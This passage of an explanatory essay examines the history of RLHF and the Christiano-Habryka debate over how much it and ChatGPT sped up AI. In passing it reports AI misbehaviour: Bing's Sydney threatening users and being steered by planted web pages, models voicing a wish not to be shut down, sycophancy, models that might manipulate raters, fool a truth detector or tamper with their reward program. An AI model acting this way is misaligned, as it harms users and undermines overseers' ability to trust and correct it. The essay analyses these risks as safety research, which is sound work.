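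Amodei was connecting scale with safety well before the founders' video. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that he and his colleagues had been betting on "scaling plus safety" while still at OpenAI. He compared large models to infrastructure that a laboratory has to build before it can do the safety research that matters. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said that models of different sizes have different safety problems, so researchers need large ones to study. That reason does not depend on human feedback. The interview was recorded before ChatGPT, so Amodei didn't invent the connection after its success. But he was already running a safety company that trained large models, and he had to explain why.

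Irving, who has since become a critic of the laboratories' approach, remembers an even earlier connection. In 2026 he told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that Amodei had argued in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on good behavior would generalize to good behavior as it was scaled up. They sketched the idea on blackboards, and Irving disagreed. His account supports the view that Amodei thought about scale and alignment together before GPT-3, but the argument differs from the one in the founders' video. The prediction Irving describes is about what happens when a well-trained model grows, while the video is about making a model large enough to train well.

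### What each speaker stands to gain

Amodei runs a company that sells large models and says it needs them for safety research. His website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with co-inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback. If he scaled up the models in order to use human feedback, both were part of one safety project. The founders' video also promotes Anthropic, and the colleagues who agreed with him in it have the same stake in this account.

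Christiano has the opposite incentive. He made his remark about generative pretraining while defending his work on human feedback against the charge that it had sped up AI. That charge would be harder to answer if OpenAI had built larger models for the sake of this work. Irving's 2026 recollection also suits his current position, since he co-founded Resolution, a research organization that aims to study alignment problems he thinks the laboratories neglect. His 2019 slides are better evidence, because he made them before anyone was arguing over who had caused the growth of language models.

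### One reason among several

Human feedback was probably one of Amodei's reasons for wanting larger models. He had co-written the 2017 paper, worked with the people trying to apply it to language, and argued with Irving about scale and alignment at the time. But there is little evidence beyond his own remark that it was the main reason OpenAI built them. Radford had begun generative pretraining independently, and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers gave reasons that would have justified larger models even if nobody had planned to collect human feedback. The phrase "the whole reason" therefore looks like later emphasis on one real motive among several.

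Even if the motive was sincere, it may not have increased the compute OpenAI used. If OpenAI would have trained GPT-3 on the same schedule without any plan for human feedback, none of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute should be attributed to RLHF. If the safety team's support brought the project forward or made it larger, some of that compute should be. A budget request or planning memo from 2019 would be much better evidence of this than another interview.

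## Did developing it speed up AI, and was it worth doing?

Critics of RLHF worry most that a method that makes AI more useful also attracts money and talent, and may bring very powerful systems closer before anyone knows how to make them safe. In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, disputed it, and the two exchanged estimates of how much the work had sped up AI.

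### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that researchers need a working basic method before they can make progress on harder problems. Someone who warns that human feedback will fail with very capable systems persuades few people if nobody has built a system that uses it. Building one also tests the warning. Christiano thinks the timing of serious failures is very uncertain, and that safety researchers have given weak arguments too much credit. He adds that much of the older alignment research matters only if human feedback needs an impractical number of judgments, so it was worth finding out whether it does.

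More ambitious proposals, such as debate, reuse the components of RLHF. Christiano also values the practical experience gained from RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, often dismisses such proposals as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that some are hardly more complicated than RLHF in which AI assistants help the labelers, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps.

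He didn't think the method had sped up AI much. At the time, he thought it mattered little to companies' revenue because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought other developers would be increasingly certain to adopt it as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small.

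Holding the method back might not have gained much time either. Christiano thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. He would rather the first AI system that can transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a low starting budget leaves room for very rapid growth. He also expects most useful safety research to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so a month gained in 2018 is worth less than a month gained near the end. One critic objected that more advanced systems would also help reckless developers and be harder to trust as research assistants.

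In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He called them wild guesses, and they cover only his own contribution, which is much smaller than the effect of the whole method.

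### Habryka's reply

Habryka thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, which was that earlier ones had said offensive or controversial things. He doubted that training on example conversations could prevent this nearly as well. He had been making this argument for about two years, and by his account, those who disagreed had replied that companies would already be working on the method if it were so commercially valuable.

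Habryka called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This overstates RLHF's role, because ChatGPT was also built on the newer GPT-3.5, trained on conversations, and free to use on a website. He also said that the two releases were a year and a half apart, but the gap was nearly two and a half years, which left more time for other improvements.

His central estimate was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of added investment in AI, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this implausibly large, so Habryka explained how it could fit into the total:

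1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was about $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally.
2. Investment varies by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of this last amount to be worth $10 billion.

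Habryka thought such a share was reasonable for the most successful AI product yet. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Christiano had argued that if one product mattered this much, all the causes of AI investment would add up to far more than the variation they had to explain. He later pointed out that this reasoning was flawed, because when causes are independent, you add the squares of their sizes rather than the sizes themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each could explain that variation, because √(100 × 10²) = 100.

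Another participant doubted the starting total. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, each could employ and equip about 55,000 people to work on it, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed instead that the major companies spent about $50 billion in total. The $10 billion would then be a fifth of their spending, so either ChatGPT had an enormous effect or the $10 billion estimate was too high.

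### From dollars to weeks

Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting investment. That was 2% to 5% of total investment, which he thought would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. As a rough check, if progress were proportional to spending, a 2% to 5% increase for a year would gain 1.0 to 2.6 weeks, though diminishing returns would reduce that.

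Christiano estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole sped up AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the added investment would do three to five times as much harm per dollar as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AI that can do most of what people can. He also gave some weight to the possibility that the release would make the race between companies much worse, and he expected higher spending in one year to lead to higher spending later. Applying only his multiplier to Christiano's separate estimate of one to two weeks would raise it to three to ten weeks.

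Both figures are for ChatGPT's effect, not RLHF's. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano gave no percentage, but thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good conversations instead. The table represents his view as 10%.

| Estimate for the ChatGPT release | Time gained if RLHF accounts for 10% | Time gained if RLHF accounts for 50% |
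|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1 to 4 weeks | 0.1 to 0.4 weeks | 0.5 to 2 weeks |
| Habryka: 8 to 16 weeks | 0.8 to 1.6 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks |

The two agreed fairly closely on the added investment, but their estimates of RLHF's harm in the table differ by a factor of about 20 to 40. A factor of five comes from the share of that investment they attribute to RLHF, and the rest from how much harm they expected each dollar to do. Nobody can measure the harm per dollar directly, but there is some evidence about RLHF's share, which depends on how well a chatbot would have worked without it.

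### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Christiano's main evidence came from two models that OpenAI sold in 2022. According to OpenAI's index of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers people had written and on outputs that labelers had given the top score of seven. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, using PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

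This is a weak test. The older model had also learned from human ratings, because OpenAI used them to choose its training examples, so the comparison can show what a reward model and reinforcement learning added but not what would have happened without human judgments. OpenAI also warned that models with the same training method might have different training data. The newer model could have had different pretraining data or other improvements, and outsiders did not know how much supervised fine-tuning it received before reinforcement learning.

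In the InstructGPT paper's better-controlled comparison, labelers preferred its outputs to those of a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, which is not a small difference. But that supervised model had learned only from written answers, whereas text-davinci-002 had also learned from the best outputs of other models, so supervised training could be a stronger alternative than the version tested in the paper.

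Users' impressions are even harder to interpret. One participant in the exchange had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small tests of whether it could pass for a person, but on the day ChatGPT came out, he or she thought it was much better at dialogue. Others noticed that ChatGPT kept track of longer conversations. An informal experiment suggested that it could read about 8,000 tokens at once, an ability that does not come from human feedback.

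The writer Gwern Branwen made a more basic objection, that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about its worst answers as well as its average ones, especially when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. Two models can do almost equally well on ordinary tests even if one is far more likely to embarrass the company.

Schulman told Patel that repeated human editing could have come fairly close to ChatGPT. This supports Christiano's view that a substitute for RLHF existed, though Schulman's team never had to build it.

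### Sydney

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, looked like a test of whether a company could sell a chatbot without RLHF. Soon after its launch in February 2023, it argued with users, threatened them and declared love to one. Habryka thought Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF, and that the result was not a viable product. If so, RLHF was what made chatbots good enough to sell.

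His argument relied on Branwen's guess that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample conversations, without RLHF. Microsoft confirmed in March that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. Branwen inferred the rest because Sydney repeated itself as pretrained models do, Microsoft had little time to build a complicated training system, and a Microsoft manager's detailed account of the safety work described fine-tuning and filters but no reward model.

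The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot before it had more training, though that may not have meant RLHF. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought the warnings had proved correct, noting that Microsoft soon limited the number of replies in a conversation.

Other accounts differ. An essay in Communications of the ACM considered whether Microsoft had switched off a filter to find out what would go wrong, or had relied on written instructions to control its chatbot, Sydney. Its author added that Microsoft might have tried to apply existing RLHF training to a newer model and failed, which would make Sydney an example of RLHF going wrong. The New Yorker described hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, but did not make clear whether they did this before or after the launch.

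The haste of early 2023 cannot fully explain Sydney's behaviour either. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in which a user reported that Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the project at Microsoft, said that versions of Sydney had been available for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia. The earliest ran on a different model, so it isn't certain which model that user encountered.

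Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it would not be a fair test of supervised training. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly. He pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA had no RLHF but did not repeat themselves in the same way. Sydney also read live search results, some of which described its own strange behavior, and users planted web pages to influence it. Parakhin said that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and began to continue the user's side of an argument.

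Schulman's account is another reason for caution. He told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were very good but unreliable, and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". These versions used the same reinforcement learning system as the company's instruction-following models, so having the method was not enough to make GPT-4 behave well. OpenAI worked on it for months more before releasing it.

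Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would fail much worse than ChatGPT. Microsoft doesn't seem to have run that experiment. In March 2023 Parakhin said the chatbot's new settings used different "fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This fits Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF, but Microsoft may have chosen it because its partner already knew how to use it, even if another method would have worked.

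### Would someone else have built it?

If another laboratory would have developed RLHF soon anyway, Christiano's team brought it forward by only a few months. Habryka objected that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which had former OpenAI staff. He wanted examples from teams without close ties to Christiano's work.

Neither DeepMind's Sparrow nor Meta's Llama 2 is evidence of independent invention, because Irving worked on Sparrow and Meta followed published papers. The smaller academic projects on robots, translation and summaries are better evidence, and they suggest the idea would almost certainly have survived without OpenAI. It is less certain how soon another group would have paid to make it work in a general chatbot.

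Christiano thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman also remembers changing direction after GPT-3, but he told Manke that the first version of training resembling ChatGPT's was in the 2017 paper, which the safety team had worked on to get models to do what people want. So he built on their work, and it's hard to know what he would have done without it. Habryka added that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up AI.

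Without RLHF, the excitement that followed ChatGPT might still have come, but later. Christiano attributed it to a gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do, and he thought GPT-4 would have closed that gap if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, bringing that increase forward by 15 weeks would add about $2.9 billion. Habryka's figure of $10 billion does not subtract the investment that might have come anyway.

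These estimates date from early 2023, and post-training has become more important since. In 2024 Patel said the latest GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, enough to win 64% of comparisons, and Schulman said post-training accounted for most of the gain. That gain came from better data and repeated rounds of post-training as well as reinforcement learning. It fits Christiano's prediction that the method would matter more over time, but by 2024 several laboratories were using it.

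Habryka and Christiano were estimating the effect of a chatbot's success, and neither included what laboratories would later gain from using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models on mathematics and programming. Laboratories that had used RLHF already had staff and software for reinforcement learning on language models, so RLHF may have brought some of that progress forward. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could be larger than the few days or weeks in dispute.

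### Does it hide problems?

RLHF trains a model to avoid outputs that look bad to labelers, which is different from avoiding outputs that are bad. Critics fear it will hide problems without fixing them, so developers will feel safe and stop looking for a deeper solution.

Christiano answers that researchers can still study models that haven't been trained with RLHF. They can also deliberately train a model with weak judges, then have stronger judges look for behavior that the weak ones wrongly approved. This produces realistic examples of a system misleading its supervisors, which a pretrained model's ordinary mistakes do not provide. He also doubts that visible problems would push companies to find deeper solutions, and expects that without RLHF they would use cruder fixes.

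Sycophancy gives some support to both sides. Preference tests can count it as an improvement, as critics feared. But the wide use of RLHF also let Shapira and colleagues study the problem in detail, though companies may still not correct a flaw that users like.

### Is imitation safer?

Some researchers would rather use models that only predict text. Such a model follows patterns in what people have written, and a user can steer it by describing a situation for it to continue. These researchers think RLHF distorts the patterns in ways nobody understands and makes the model behave more like an agent with goals. They cite research from Anthropic in which larger models, and models with more RLHF, more often expressed a desire not to be shut down.

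Others pointed out that the research had also found much the same behavior in large models without RLHF. Christiano thought that most of the changes critics described appear during supervised fine-tuning. One of the critics' main examples, a model that gave nearly the same answer again and again, was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning.

He also thought some ways of steering a pretrained model would be more dangerous than imitating a careful person. For example, a user who wants better answers might ask the model to continue a text supposedly written by a future superhuman AI. He suspected that the difference in safety between equally useful models was small and that experiments would have to settle the question.

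Christiano accepts one version of the objection, that a model trained to get high ratings may learn to get them by manipulating the people who give them. A thought experiment from the same discussion shows why two models that behave identically might not be equally risky. Suppose researchers reward one model whenever a detector inside it indicates that it is telling the truth, then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs. Both write the same text, but only the first model's training could reward fooling the detector, so the detector is less trustworthy for that model.

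### Does it draw effort from harder problems?

If human feedback cannot work for very powerful systems, improving it may give the impression that the field is making progress and draw people away from approaches that could work. Christiano says this would be a strong argument if its premise were true, because most of the benefits he claims would disappear, but he thinks the premise is unproven. Most of the difficulties people describe begin only after AI exceeds human ability, and nobody knows how far after. He thinks it is an open question whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions, and says the existing arguments might justify a probability of 50% but not 90%.

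Christiano doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He wants work that addresses a specific problem, such as getting correct answers to questions that people can't check, or making systems reliable when a single mistake would be disastrous.

Even research on failures can make AI more capable. One critic imagined researchers who want to observe an AI system tampering with the program that calculates its reward. Their first precaution prevents the tampering, so they add a reward for exploring. The system eventually learns enough to take over the program, but the researchers have also shown others that exploration makes systems more capable. Christiano thought researchers could run such experiments using existing methods, with weak systems and weak supervisors, and still learn a lot about stronger ones.

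### Alignment research that pays for itself

Leike and colleagues had asked for alignment methods that cost little, and RLHF did better than that. It made InstructGPT more useful to customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to pay for training that also made the model more truthful. Supporters can therefore describe RLHF as alignment research that paid for itself. Habryka's complaint is based on the same commercial benefit, because a method that increases profits also increases investment.

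Christiano conceded much of this in October 2023. He told Patel that getting AI systems to do what people want is part of the technology, so alignment research contributes to every other harm from AI, including its use by authoritarian governments. These governments now need many people to cooperate, and reliable AI could replace those people. Poor alignment would leave some protection against this, but he thought few other ways of getting that protection would sacrifice as much. In his view, policymakers who want to slow AI should restrict other parts of the technology first.

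He also said that slowing AI would be good overall, and that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, although he wasn't sure. He thought the harm was smaller than it appeared because the publicity also led governments to start preparing. He guessed that if AI had slowed by a year in 2023, faster progress later would have made up half to two-thirds of that year, leaving a net delay of four to six months.

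Overall, he judged that alignment research remains worthwhile, because it would significantly reduce the risk of AI taking control from people before it sped up AI by as much as a year. Nobody has measured either the reduction in risk or the speedup. Someone who thinks RLHF will not help with very powerful systems can accept his figures for acceleration, even the estimate of a few days, and still conclude that the work did more harm than good.

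### Why the ratio depends on the alternative

Dividing the method's impact by its cost gives no single answer. Suppose a team spends $1 million developing a training method that is worth $100 million a year to its users. The team's counterfactual impact depends on what would have happened without its work.

| Without the team | Benefit due to the team | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops the method for ten years | $1 billion | $1,000 |
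| Another laboratory develops it a year later | $100 million | $100 |
| Another laboratory develops it three months later | $25 million | $25 |
| The same, but a simpler method gives 80% of the benefit in the meantime | $5 million | $5 |

The cost also depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the last row, the other laboratory would have spent its own $1 million three months later. If the team's published work saves it that expense, the only net cost is that of spending $1 million three months early. At an interest rate of 8% a year, that is about $20,000, which raises the benefit per dollar from $5 to $250.

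The harm from speeding up AI is likewise smaller if somebody else would have done the work. One critic argued to Christiano that his work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit.

But the benefit and the harm need not shrink equally. Much of the benefit Christiano claims comes from letting researchers start sooner on methods such as debate. He had expected these to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research did not work well until models improved. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods suited to smaller models. Christiano considers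 this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.
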